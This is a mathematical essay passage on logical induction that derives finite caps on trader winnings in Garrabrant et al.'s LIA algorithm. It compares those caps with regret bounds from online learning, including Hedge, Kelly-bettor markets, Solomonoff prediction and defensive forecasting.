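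$$\text{“On day } g(L)+1 \text{, the price of } G_L \text{ is below 50 cents.”}$$

The market and $g$ are programs that always finish, so the price of $G_L$ on day $g(L)+1$ can be computed, and Γ can therefore prove or disprove $G_L$. Either $G_L$ is true and its price that day is below 50 cents, or it is false and its price is at least 50 cents. In both cases the price is wrong by at least 50 cents, so the settling time of $G_L$ is longer than $g(L)$. The sentence $G_L$ consists of the digits of $L$ and a fixed-length description of $g$ and the market. Since $L$ has few digits compared with its size (a million has seven), $G_L$ fits within $L$ characters for every sufficiently large $L$.

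*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes the same obstacle for someone waiting to see whether a program will halt. The Busy Beaver function gives the longest running time among halting programs of a given length, and it grows so fast that no computable waiting period is long enough for every halting program.

### Is logical induction at fault?

The argument with $G_L$ applies to any program that posts a price for every sentence on every day, however the program chooses its prices. It doesn't rely on traders, exploitation or non-dogmatism. A better criterion or a much faster computer wouldn't help, as long as the forecaster is still a program that the theory can describe.

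The forecaster that keeps a price at 0 until it finds a proof, then moves it to 1, has the same problem. Its settling time for a theorem is the time it takes to find the proof. Short theorems can have enormously long proofs, and no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, because such a bound would again make provability decidable. The altered version of LIA is never slower than this forecaster on any theorem, since it too moves to 1 when the proof appears. So the waiting times are uncomputable because no program can decide the theory, and logical induction does not add to them.

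However, this defence covers only the worst case over all sentences. It doesn't justify the lack of a bound on settling time where one might be possible, for instance on a diagonal of theorems whose proofs are long but of known length. It also doesn't justify a market that posts zeros for $10^{100}$ days, since no computability theorem requires a forecaster to do that.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) conclude more broadly, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, that a theory giving practical odds on an open conjecture "cannot exist", and that the realistic aim is to learn good behaviour in the limit. Their own theory concerns agents that make decisions. It requires an agent to keep testing every efficiently computable recommendation and to follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. The results above support only the narrower conclusion that no program can meet a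 computable deadline on every sentence. A program may still give excellent odds on many conjectures, and someone may be able to prove that it does so for a restricted class.

### Buying speed with computation

Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between the number of days an inductor takes to settle and the work it does on each day, but they left it to others to measure. A later Alignment Forum post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, makes one form of this trade-off exact. If we keep only days $2^{2^n}$ (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) of an ordinary logical inductor, whose traders run in polynomial time, and renumber them from 1, we get a logical inductor that withstands even traders with exponential running time.

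A polynomial-time trader on the original market can imitate any exponential-time trader on the thinned market by making the same trades on the kept days and doing nothing on the others. On new day $n$, the exponential-time trader needs at most about $2^{n^c}$ steps for some constant $c$. The original day number is $2^{2^n}$, so a polynomial-time trader may take $2^{k \cdot 2^n}$ steps for any fixed constant $k$, which is far more once $n$ is large. If the exponential-time trader exploited the thinned market, its imitator would exploit the original.

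As with keeping every hundredth day, thinning the market this way only renumbers the days, so a price that had settled by day 65,536 has now settled by day 4. No amount of extra work per day can produce computable deadlines, because the thinned market is itself a logical inductor and Proposition 5.5.1 applies to it too.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each recommendation takes time of order $g(t)$ to compute at step $t$, a decision-making agent can meet their criterion in time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ may grow as slowly as one likes provided it grows without bound. But a slower-growing $q$ means the agent takes longer to consider many recommendations. It can run only about $q(t)$ of them at step $t$, so if $q(t)$ is $\log_2 t$, it can't run a thousand until about step $2^{1000}$.

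Neither result relates computing time to how fast prices approach their limits, and that question appears to be open. Any answer would have to be limited to a particular class of sentences, because there is no computable convergence rate over all sentences that extra computation could improve.

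## Drawing a finite bound out of the known algorithm

Although no program can compute a deadline for each of LIA's prices, the algorithm contains numbers that limit how much each trader can ever win. Garrabrant and colleagues use those numbers only to prove that no trader wins an unlimited amount. The numbers also limit how many mistakes of a given kind LIA can make.

LIA has three parts. *MarketMaker* sets prices against a single trader, *Budgeter* limits a trader's losses, and *TradingFirm* combines all efficiently computable traders into one. Each day TradingFirm produces a combined order, and MarketMaker sets that day's prices in response.

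### Setting prices against one trader

A trader's order for day $n$ is a formula that gives the number of shares the trader would buy or sell at any given prices. Before posting prices, MarketMaker takes this formula as input and searches for prices at which the day's trade can gain the trader at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

To see why such prices exist, take any price list $V$ and adjust it. Raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, lower it by the number the trader would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

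$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_n(V)[\varphi])\big),$$

where $T_n(V)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of φ that the trader buys at prices $V$, with sales counted as negative. The adjustment is continuous because the orders are. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was, and the possible price lists form a cube with one dimension per sentence. At a price list that the adjustment doesn't move, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0. Neither kind of trade can make money.

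For example, suppose a trader orders $0.7 - p$ shares of φ when the price is $p$. The adjustment sends every price to 0.7, where the trader does nothing. On day 10 the permitted gain is about 0.001 dollars, so MarketMaker can accept any price from about 0.697 to 0.701. At 0.69 the trader would buy a hundredth of a share and could gain 0.0031 dollars, which exceeds the limit.

The permitted gains add up to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots$, which is never more than 1. The total gain of a trader that faces MarketMaker alone therefore never exceeds a dollar, on any day and in any truth assignment.

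### Budgets and weights

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, and adding their orders together isn't enough. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined orders gain nothing, and MarketMaker would leave the prices as they are.

Budgeter takes a trader and a whole number of dollars $b$. It passes on the trader's orders unchanged as long as the trader's plausible worth stays above $-b$. On the first day that an order could take the trader below $-b$, Budgeter scales the order down so that the worst case is exactly $-b$. For example, if the budget is \$2, the trader is down \$1.50 in some surviving truth assignment, and today's order could lose another \$1 there, Budgeter halves the order. From the next day on, it permanently blocks the trader's orders, even if the deductive process later rules out the truth assignment in which the trader lost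 its money.

TradingFirm works from a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. It gives each trader every budget from one dollar up and adds the results with weights that shrink along both lists:

$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}.$$

Here $B_n^{k,b}$ is trader $k$'s order on day $n$ after Budgeter has limited the trader to a budget of $b$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so day $n$ involves only $n$ traders. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a trader's possible losses over $n$ days are bounded. All copies of the trader with budgets above that bound place the same order, so TradingFirm can add their weights into a single term.

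No program can separate the polynomial-time programs from the rest, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day $n$, TradingFirm runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, it places no order that day.

### The cost of one day

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of sentences with rational prices until one passes the test. The search always ends because every price list close enough to the fixed point passes, and some of those lists contain only rational prices.

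MarketMaker's test of each price list is finite because only the sentences in the day's order matter, but $m$ sentences have $2^m$ truth assignments. With just ten sentences and prices in steps of a thousandth, MarketMaker has to check about $10^{30}$ price lists against 1,024 truth assignments each. Later days need finer steps and involve more sentences. Budgeter also has to work through the surviving truth assignments for every trader. Running the traders adds more computation, since a trader whose running time is bounded by $n^{100}$ may use $10^{100}$ steps on day 10.

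The order in which the programmer lists the traders and the price lists affects LIA's prices as well as its running time. MarketMaker stops at the first price list that passes, so two correct versions of LIA can assign different prices to the same sentence on the same day. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency. The bounds that follow hold for every version and are measured in days, regardless of how long each day takes to compute.

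### A cap on each trader's winnings

Pick any day $n$ and any truth assignment that the deductive process has not ruled out by then. MarketMaker keeps the worth of the whole mixture below 1. Budgeter keeps each copy's loss to its budget, so after weighting, all the copies together can be down by at most

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b \;=\; \Big(\sum_{k \ge 1} 2^{-k}\Big)\Big(\sum_{b \ge 1} b\,2^{-b}\Big) \;=\; 1 \times 2 \;=\; 2 .$$

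Now let $w$ be the worth of one particular copy, trader $k$ with budget $b$. It contributes $2^{-k-b}\,w$ to the mixture, and the other copies can pull the total down by at most 2. Hence $2^{-k-b}\,w - 2 < 1$, and

$$w < 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

A trader can win only what the other traders lose, which is at most two dollars, plus the one dollar that MarketMaker allows the mixture to gain. The bound includes the factor $2^{k+b}$ because each of the trader's dollars has a weight of only $2^{-k-b}$ in the mixture.

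This cap follows from two lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that LIA is a logical inductor, though they do not state the cap themselves. The first lemma is that MarketMaker's opponent cannot exploit it, and the second is that TradingFirm exploits any market that some efficiently computable trader exploits. The cap on the copy with a budget also applies to trader $k$ itself if the trader's plausible worth stays above $-b$ from the day it joins.

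### From winnings to mistakes

Suppose the trader in tenth place follows a sequence of theorems. Whenever the day's theorem costs 0.9 or less, it buys one share, and it never holds more than two shares that still await a proof. It can't lose two dollars, so a budget of $b = 2$ covers it, and its worth stays below $3 \cdot 2^{12} = 12{,}288$ dollars. Each purchase earns at least 0.1 once the proof arrives. LIA can therefore offer this trader at most about 123,000 such bargains that the deductive process goes on to confirm. (The trader's orders have to be continuous, so it will also buy fractions of a share at prices slightly above 0.9. On a sequence of theorems those purchases only add to its profit.)

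A trader that reinvests its winnings gives a far smaller bound. Suppose it starts with two dollars, buys as many shares as it has dollars whenever the price is 0.9 or less, and waits for the proof before buying again. Each confirmed purchase multiplies its money by at least 1.1, so after $m$ of them it has at least $2 \times 1.1^m$ dollars. If this trader is in tenth place, the cap limits $m$ to at most 91.

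| Place in the list, $k$ (with $b = 2$) | Cap in dollars | Most confirmed purchases, one share each | Most confirmed purchases, reinvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 240 | 26 |
| 10 | 12,288 | 122,880 | 91 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 382 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰² | 1.3 × 10³⁰³ | 7,291 |

The limit on purchases doubles with each step down the list when stakes are fixed, but grows by about seven per step with reinvestment, because compound growth reaches even an enormous cap fairly quickly. The two strategies are different programs, so they have different positions in the list, but the reinvesting one is only a little more complicated.

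These limits don't cover two kinds of mistake. LIA may misprice sentences before the trader joins, which adds at most $k-1$ days. (A program can refer to its own text, so the trader can be written to wait until it has joined and then start afresh.) LIA may also misprice sentences while the trader is waiting for a proof, and it can make very many of these mistakes when proofs are slow.

### How often a price can swing

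The trader from the convergence theorem needs no proofs, because it makes money by selling shares back. Its cap therefore limits the price movements of any sentence, including one the theory can never decide.

Choose a level $a$ and a gap ε. The trader holds between zero and one share of φ. It is fully invested whenever the price falls below $a$ and fully out whenever the price rises above $a + \varepsilon$. To keep its orders continuous it starts buying just under $a + \varepsilon/4$ and starts selling just over $a + 3\varepsilon/4$, so each share it buys and resells earns at least $\varepsilon/2$. It can never be down a full dollar, and a budget of $b = 1$ is enough. If the price makes $m$ round trips across the gap after the trader joins, then

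$$m \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{2} < 3 \cdot 2^{k+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m < \frac{12 \cdot 2^k}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a gap of 0.1 and a trader in tenth place, the limit is again about 123,000 round trips. If the trader reinvests, each round trip multiplies its money by at least 1.05, and the limit drops to 178.

To cover swings at every level, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into twenty strips of width 0.05 and assign a reinvesting trader to each. Any move of more than 0.1 crosses at least one whole strip. If all twenty traders are among the first thirty in the list, the price of φ can make at most 914 round trips across each strip. That is at most 1,829 crossings per strip, counting both directions and a possible unfinished trip. So after day 30 the price can make at most 36,580 separate moves of more than 0.1.

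### How many mistakes, but not when

These limits bound the number of errors but don't give a time by which the errors stop. The derivation doesn't refer to dates, because the cap on winnings is the same every day.

The price of "program M halts" might stay near 0.3 for as long as M runs and then rise to nearly 1 when M stops. That is only one large move, so it is well within the limit on the number of such moves, no matter how late it happens.

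A trader could force the market to reach good prices by a deadline if it could keep raising its stakes, because later mistakes would then cost the market more. But a bet on an unproved sentence can lose, so the trader can bet only what it has, and its money grows only when the market makes mistakes. During a long stretch of good prices its stake doesn't grow, and a mistake at the end costs the market no more than one at the beginning.

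Once φ has a proof, on day $s$ say, the risk is gone. The trader that buys $2^n$ shares of φ on each day $n$ from then on already gave a deadline, but one that depended on an unknown constant. In LIA the cap supplies that constant. If the trader is in place $k$ and has a budget of one dollar, then

$$2^n\,\big(1 - P_n(\varphi)\big) < 3 \cdot 2^{k+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - P_n(\varphi) < 6 \cdot 2^{\,k-n}.$$

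LIA's price for φ stays above 0.9 from day $s$ or day $k+6$, whichever is later, onward. That day is a settling time, and a program can compute it from φ and $s$ by finding this trader's place in the list.

### The trader's place in the list

The bound depends on $k$, and the programmer, who chooses the list, can put any one trader first. With $b = 1$, this caps that trader's winnings at 12 dollars. But if the weights sum to at most 1, no more than 1,024 traders can have a weight of $1/1{,}024$ or above.

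If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, most traders have very large caps. There are about $2^{100}$ strings of fewer than 100 bits, so a 100-bit program could be at around place $10^{30}$, and its cap would then have about $3 \times 10^{29}$ digits.

Setting the weight by the program's length instead of its place fixes this. If the programs are written in a code where none is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-\ell}$, for programs of $\ell$ bits, add up to at most 1. The same derivation then gives a cap of $3 \cdot 2^{\ell + b}$. For a 100-bit trader with $b = 1$, this is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. That is still huge, but a reinvesting trader of that length reaches it after 746 confirmed purchases at a price of 0.9 or less.

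The joining rule also has to change, because otherwise the 100-bit trader might not place its first order until day $10^{30}$. TradingFirm could admit every program of up to $n$ bits on day $n$, so that this trader would join on day 100. TradingFirm would then have to run up to about $2^{n+1}$ programs on day $n$, instead of $n$.

Weights of this kind also answer a complaint about LIA. *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a comparison of LIA to a machine that writes books by printing all possible strings in an arbitrary order. A reply objects that, by Occam's razor, traders with short descriptions should be more useful. The cap makes this precise. If a short program can spot the market's mistakes, the market can make only a few of them before the program's winnings reach the cap. The argument does not help with a pattern that only a very long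 program can describe.

A cleverer design cannot, in general, remove the exponential factor. The trader that showed no fixed cap on profits can work stores answers to self-referential sentences and doubles its money with each one. Each answer takes one bit of its program, so a program with $r$ stored answers is only slightly longer than $r$ bits and turns one dollar into $2^r$ dollars. No computable market over Peano arithmetic can prevent this, so a cap that doubles with each extra bit is close to the best possible across all programs of a given length.

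The exponential factor for the budget, however, can be avoided by replacing the weight $2^{-b}$ with $1/\big(b(b+1)(b+2)\big)$. The copies can then lose at most half a dollar in total, and the cap becomes $1.5 \cdot 2^k \cdot b(b+1)(b+2)$. For a trader that needs a budget of 100 dollars, the cap is about $1.5 \times 10^6 \cdot 2^k$, compared with $3.8 \times 10^{30} \cdot 2^k$ under the original weights. The original weights give a lower cap for budgets of up to eight dollars.

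### A property of LIA, not of logical inductors

The spoiled market that posts zeros for $10^{100}$ days and LIA's prices afterwards is still a logical inductor, but the cap on a trader's winnings does not apply to it, because MarketMaker did not set its early prices. The trader that collects free shares of "1+1=2" wins about $10^{100}$ dollars there. Under LIA's own prices, the same trader could never win more than about $7 \times 10^{15}$ dollars if it were fiftieth in the enumeration of traders and had a budget of one dollar.

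The criterion alone gives a weaker result, with no numerical bound. Suppose a single program describes an infinite series of traders and can produce each day's orders in polynomial time. The $k$th trader does nothing before day $k$ and never risks more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in any logical inductor, there is some $k$ for which the $k$th trader's plausible worth never reaches $k$ dollars. Otherwise one trader could copy trader 2 at half size, trader 8 at a quarter, trader 24 at an eighth, and so on. The copies would risk less than a dollar in total, and their gains would be at least 1, 2, 3 and more dollars, without limit.

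The spoiled market also satisfies this theorem. Let the $k$th trader wait until day $k$ and then take $k$ shares of "1+1=2" if they are free. Every trader up to number $10^{100}$ reaches its target, and the later ones fail. The theorem implies that some trader in the series fails, but not which one. Using the 12,288-dollar figure or the 91-purchase limit requires knowing that the prices came from LIA and where its programmer put the trader in the list.

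## Comparing the result with regret bounds in online learning

LIA's cap on each trader's winnings resembles the regret bounds that online learning researchers have proved, with explicit numbers, since the late 1980s. Those bounds are examples of finite-time guarantees. LIA applies many of the same techniques to a harder problem, so the comparison also helps to show which features of that problem are obstacles to such a guarantee.

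### Exponential weights

In the basic problem, a forecaster hears from $N$ experts each round, makes a forecast, and then learns the answer. Each expert's loss for the round is between 0 and 1. The answers can be anything, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's program may choose them.

Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, gives each of $N$ experts a starting weight of $1/N$. Each round it divides its stake among the experts in proportion to their weights, so its loss is the weighted average of theirs. It then multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss in the round and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate.

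To bound the regret after $T$ rounds, we can bound the total weight $W_T$ from both sides. Let $L$ be Hedge's total loss and $L_i$ that of expert $i$. The total weight is at least the weight of any one expert, which is $\frac1N e^{-\eta L_i}$. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's shows that a round in which Hedge loses $\hat\ell$ multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta\hat\ell + \eta^2/8}$. Hence

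$$\frac1N e^{-\eta L_i} \;\le\; W_T \;\le\; e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L_i \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ minimizes the right-hand side, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

| Experts | Rounds | Regret at most | Regret per round at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 |
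| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,859 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 |

Multiplying the number of experts by a thousand raises the bound only from 186 to 263, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $N$. Setting η requires knowing $T$, but the forecaster can avoid this requirement by restarting in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which increases the bound by a factor of less than 3.5.

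Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this bound uses one formula, fixed in advance, for every set of experts and every sequence of answers. It also rules out the kind of spoiling that the definition of a logical inductor allows. For example, if a forecaster lost a full point in each of its first 10,000 rounds while one of its 1,000 experts lost nothing, its regret would be 10,000, which violates the bound.

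Even so, the bound doesn't give a settling time. Suppose all 1,000 experts give the same correct advice for 9,000 rounds and then begin to disagree. The first 9,000 rounds don't distinguish good experts from bad ones, and all of Hedge's regret falls in the last 1,000.

### Infinitely many experts

Hedge also works with an infinite list of experts if their starting weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ add up to at most 1. The same proof gives

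$$L - L_i \le \frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

for every expert $i$. With $\eta = \sqrt{8/T}$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{T/8}\,\big(1 + \ln(1/w_i)\big)$. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 280 against an expert with weight $2^{-10}$, and at most 2,486 against one with weight $2^{-100}$.

Against an expert with weight $2^{-1000}$, the bound is about 24,500, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 10,000 points in 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed regret per round against that expert falls to 0.1 only after about six million rounds. But the forecaster can calculate that number of rounds in advance, while nobody can calculate in advance the $N$ in a theorem about logical inductors in general.

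### Markets of Kelly bettors

A prediction market can serve the same function as Hedge if its traders follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies such traders. A trader who gives an event probability $p_i$ when the market price is a lower $p$ stakes the fraction $(p_i - p)/(1-p)$ of its wealth on the event. If the price is higher than $p_i$, the trader stakes the fraction $(p - p_i)/p$ against it.

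Let the traders' wealth add up to 1. Buying and selling then balance when the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders each have half the wealth, and one gives an event probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. The price is 0.6. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by its belief divided by the price, which leaves them with 0.75 and 0.25. Bayes' rule would update the probability that each trader is right in exactly the same way. If the traders hold the same beliefs about the next event, its price is 0.75.

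The regret bound follows in one line because the bets only move money between traders. Measure loss by the *log loss*, which is $-\ln p$ when an event with price $p$ happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. A trader with starting wealth $w_i$ ends with $w_i e^{L - L_i}$, and nobody can own more than the total of 1. So

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This regret bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so a market with 1,000 equally rich traders never falls more than ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 behind the best of them in total log loss.

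This limits the number of errors on a sequence of true sentences. Suppose one of the 1,000 traders always assigns probability 1. Its loss is zero, so the market's total loss is at most 6.9. Each price of 0.9 or less adds at least 0.105 to that loss, so there are at most 65 such prices. A similar argument about conserved wealth gives LIA's limit of 91 confirmed purchases for a reinvesting trader in tenth place, which has a similar starting weight. That limit is looser because LIA divides each trader's weight among many budgets and lets the traders gain a little from the market. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and describe their results as an extension of the same idea to all the sentences of a formal language.

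The guarantee depends on how much the traders bet. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with fixed random beliefs bet on a coin-toss event for 150 rounds. The price closely tracked the observed frequency when they followed the full Kelly rule, but stayed volatile when they staked only a fifth as much. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of its own belief, with weight λ, and the market price, with weight $1-\lambda$. The market's regret against the trader's own belief is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_i)/\lambda$. For a trader with a hundredth of the wealth ($w_i = 0.01$), this bound is 4.6 under the full rule and 23 at one fifth.

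### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction extends the same idea by using every computable hypothesis as an expert. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave a first bound on the theory's errors 14 years after proposing it.

The theory concerns an unknown source that produces a sequence of bits. The source may be random, but some program must be able to compute its probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor $M$ mixes all such sources and gives a source μ a prior weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Let $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ be the probabilities that the predictor and the true source give to a 1 in round $t$. Then

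$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

The right-hand side is half the logarithm of one over the true source's prior weight. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the more general form, in which the same logarithm bounds the total error under several measures of error.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the sum is at most 347. The expected number of rounds on which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700 over all time. If the source is deterministic, so that its program prints the sequence, the predictor guesses the next bit wrongly at most about 1,000 times. Each wrong guess at least halves the probability $M$ gives the sequence so far, and this probability can't fall below the prior weight of the true program.

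As with the Kelly market, this bound limits the total error but not how long errors can continue. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that for random sources the bound covers only the expected total loss, so later losses are small for most sequences but may be large for unusual ones.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports a stronger result, also due to Solomonoff, that every predictor satisfying the theorem is uncomputable. The proof resembles the argument about sentences that refer to their own prices. Given any computable predictor, let the next bit be 1 exactly when the predictor assigns 1 a probability below 0.5. The resulting sequence is computable, so $K(\mu)$ is finite, but the predictor is off by at least 0.5 in every round, so its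 total error is infinite.

Logical inductors do approach Solomonoff's predictor in one sense. For a sequence of bits that the axioms don't constrain, let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of "the sequence begins with $x$". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is a constant $C > 0$ such that $P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x)$ for every finite string $x$. Predicting with the limiting prices would therefore incur at most $\ln(1/C)$ more log loss than Solomonoff's method. But the limiting prices are also uncomputable, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of the prices on any given day.

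### Defensive forecasting

Kelly markets and Solomonoff's predictor forecast by averaging. *Defensive forecasting* instead searches for a forecast that no bettor can profit from, and LIA's MarketMaker does the same.

In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, a sceptic announces before each forecast how it will bet at every possible price. If the bets are fair and vary smoothly enough with the price, the forecaster can always find a price at which the sceptic's capital does not grow, whatever the outcome. MarketMaker does the same for a list of prices, except that it allows a tiny gain each day.

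The closest relative of LIA is the algorithm that Vovk (2007) built from this step in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*. Its experts may "second-guess" the forecaster, so their advice can depend on the forecast, as long as it depends continuously. For instance, since people tend to be overconfident, a useful expert might lower a forecast of 95 per cent to 85. A LIA trader whose orders depend on the day's price second-guesses in the same way.

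With $K$ such experts and squared loss, Vovk defined the quantity

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,2(L - L_k)},$$

which equals $K$ at the start. Each round, the forecaster finds a forecast that keeps this sum from growing, whatever the answer. No single term can then exceed $K$, so the regret against every expert is at most $\frac12 \ln K$. For log loss, the bound is $\ln K$.

With 1,000 experts, the squared-loss regret is at most 3.5 after any number of rounds, while Hedge's bound is 186 after 10,000 rounds. The squared-loss bound is smaller because squared loss penalises large errors disproportionately, so a forecast between those of two disagreeing experts has a lower loss than the experts' average. The bound also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Vovk notes that the known bound for a plain weighted average is four times as large.

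Defensive forecasting can also produce calibrated forecasts without using experts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with the problem of making the average forecast match the share of events that happen. A forecaster can do this by forecasting 1 when past forecasts have been too low in total, and 0 otherwise. After an initial forecast of 0, this rule repeats the previous outcome, and after $T$ rounds the average forecast differs from the share of events that happened by at most $1/T$.

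Properly calibrated forecasts match the observed frequencies at each level of confidence. For each possible forecast $p$, the algorithm in Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* adds up the past errors, giving more weight to rounds in which the forecast was close to $p$. If the total is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, it crosses zero somewhere, and the algorithm forecasts a value of $p$ where that happens. The algorithm also includes a small term that pulls forecasts towards 0.5. With forecasts chosen this way, the new error cannot add systematically to the old ones, and the accumulated error after $N$ rounds is at most a known constant times $\sqrt N$.

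For example, consider the forecasts between 0.75 and 0.85, with the edges of the range blurred by 0.01. The forecasts in this range and the outcomes can differ in total by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{0.01} + 0.1^2\Big) N}\,,$$

which is 577 after 10,000 rounds. If 5,000 forecasts fell well inside the range, their average is within 0.12 of the true frequency. If only three did, the bound gives no information about them. But the user of Vovk's algorithm can count the forecasts and work out the margin, which the calibration theorem for logical inductors doesn't allow.

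The required calculation is also far easier than LIA's. The algorithm prices only one event per round, so it can find its forecast by repeatedly halving an interval, whereas MarketMaker has to search through whole lists of prices. Perdomo and Recht point out that the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

Finite bounds for calibration depend on how strictly one defines it. According to Perdomo and Recht, the error grows like $\sqrt T$ if the ranges of forecast values have blurred edges, as they do in logical induction. For most algorithms that use sharply separated forecast values, the error grows like $T^{2/3}$, and Perdomo and Recht's version has to round its forecasts at random.

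### Matching the parts

| Part | Online learning | LIA |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Expert who gives a forecast | Trader who places an order |
| Starting influence | Prior weight $w_i$ | $2^{-k-b}$ for trader $k$ with budget $b$ |
| Running score | Regret against the expert | Trader's plausible worth |
| Setting the forecast | Weighted average or root of a continuous function | Fixed point of a continuous function |
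| Source of answers | The outcome, after every round | The deductive process, on any later day or never |
| Limit on the score | $\ln(1/w_i)$ for log loss | $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars |

The limits in the last row are on different scales. Regret in a Kelly market is the logarithm of the factor by which a trader has multiplied its wealth, and its limit is logarithmic in the starting weight, while LIA's cap is inversely proportional to that weight. The logarithm of LIA's cap grows in proportion to $k + b$, which is why reinvestment led to limits on the number of mistakes that grow by only about seven per place in the list.

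For squared loss, we can turn any expert into a trader exactly. Suppose the market price of the day's sentence is $p$, the expert's forecast is $q$, and the truth is $y$, which is 1 or 0. Let the trader buy $q - p$ shares, or sell if the number is negative. Its profit is $(q-p)(y-p)$, and a little algebra gives

$$(p-y)^2 - (q-y)^2 \;=\; 2(q-p)(y-p) - (q-p)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the market's regret for the day. If the price is 0.6, the expert's forecast is 0.9 and the sentence is true, the regret is $0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15$. The trader buys 0.3 shares and makes 12 cents, so the right-hand side is also $2 \times 0.12 - 0.09 = 0.15$. Because the subtracted term is never negative, total regret is at most twice the trader's total profit, and any bound on the profit also bounds the regret.

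### Where the match breaks

The trader in this calculation has to stay within its budget, so slow answers can stop it from buying. Suppose the expert always forecasts 1 on a sequence of theorems, and the market price is stuck at 0.5. The trader buys half a share each day for 25 cents. After 40 days without a proof, it is down \$10 in the truth assignment that makes all 40 sentences false. If its budget is \$10, Budgeter blocks it the next day, even though every bet was good. A trader can instead wait for proofs before buying again, but the market may then misprice sentences in the meantime without losing money to it. Researchers in online learning have extended regret bounds to delayed answers, but the bounds grow with the delay.

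If the theory never decides a sentence, there is no loss to record and no regret. But a trader's plausible worth can still rise through bets on how such sentences relate to one another. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". Suppose a share of φ costs 60 cents and a share of "not not φ" costs 50. The trader sells a tenth of a share of φ and buys a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The two sentences always have the same truth value, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps one cent, whether or not the theory ever decides φ.

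An expert who advises on one sentence at a time cannot make this trade. A second-guessing expert who advises on both sentences at once can partly imitate it by replacing the two prices with their average, 55 cents. The combined squared loss then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if φ is true and from 0.61 to 0.605 if φ is false. Such a bet on a relation therefore corresponds to regret, but the comparison class must contain experts for every pattern of related sentences, and the forecaster must set all the prices together.

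A growing comparison class is not a serious obstacle if it grows slowly. Only $n$ traders take part on LIA's day $n$, and Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is 215 for 10,000 experts, not much more than for 1,000. If a Kelly bettor keeps its starting wealth and first bets on day $s$, the market's regret against it from then on is still at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. But if a designer admitted all programs of up to $T$ bits by day $T$ and weighted them equally, Hedge's bound would be about $0.59\,T$, which is more than the total error of $0.5\,T$ from forecasting 0.5 every day. Infinitely many traders therefore require unequal weights, and the bound is worse for traders with less weight.

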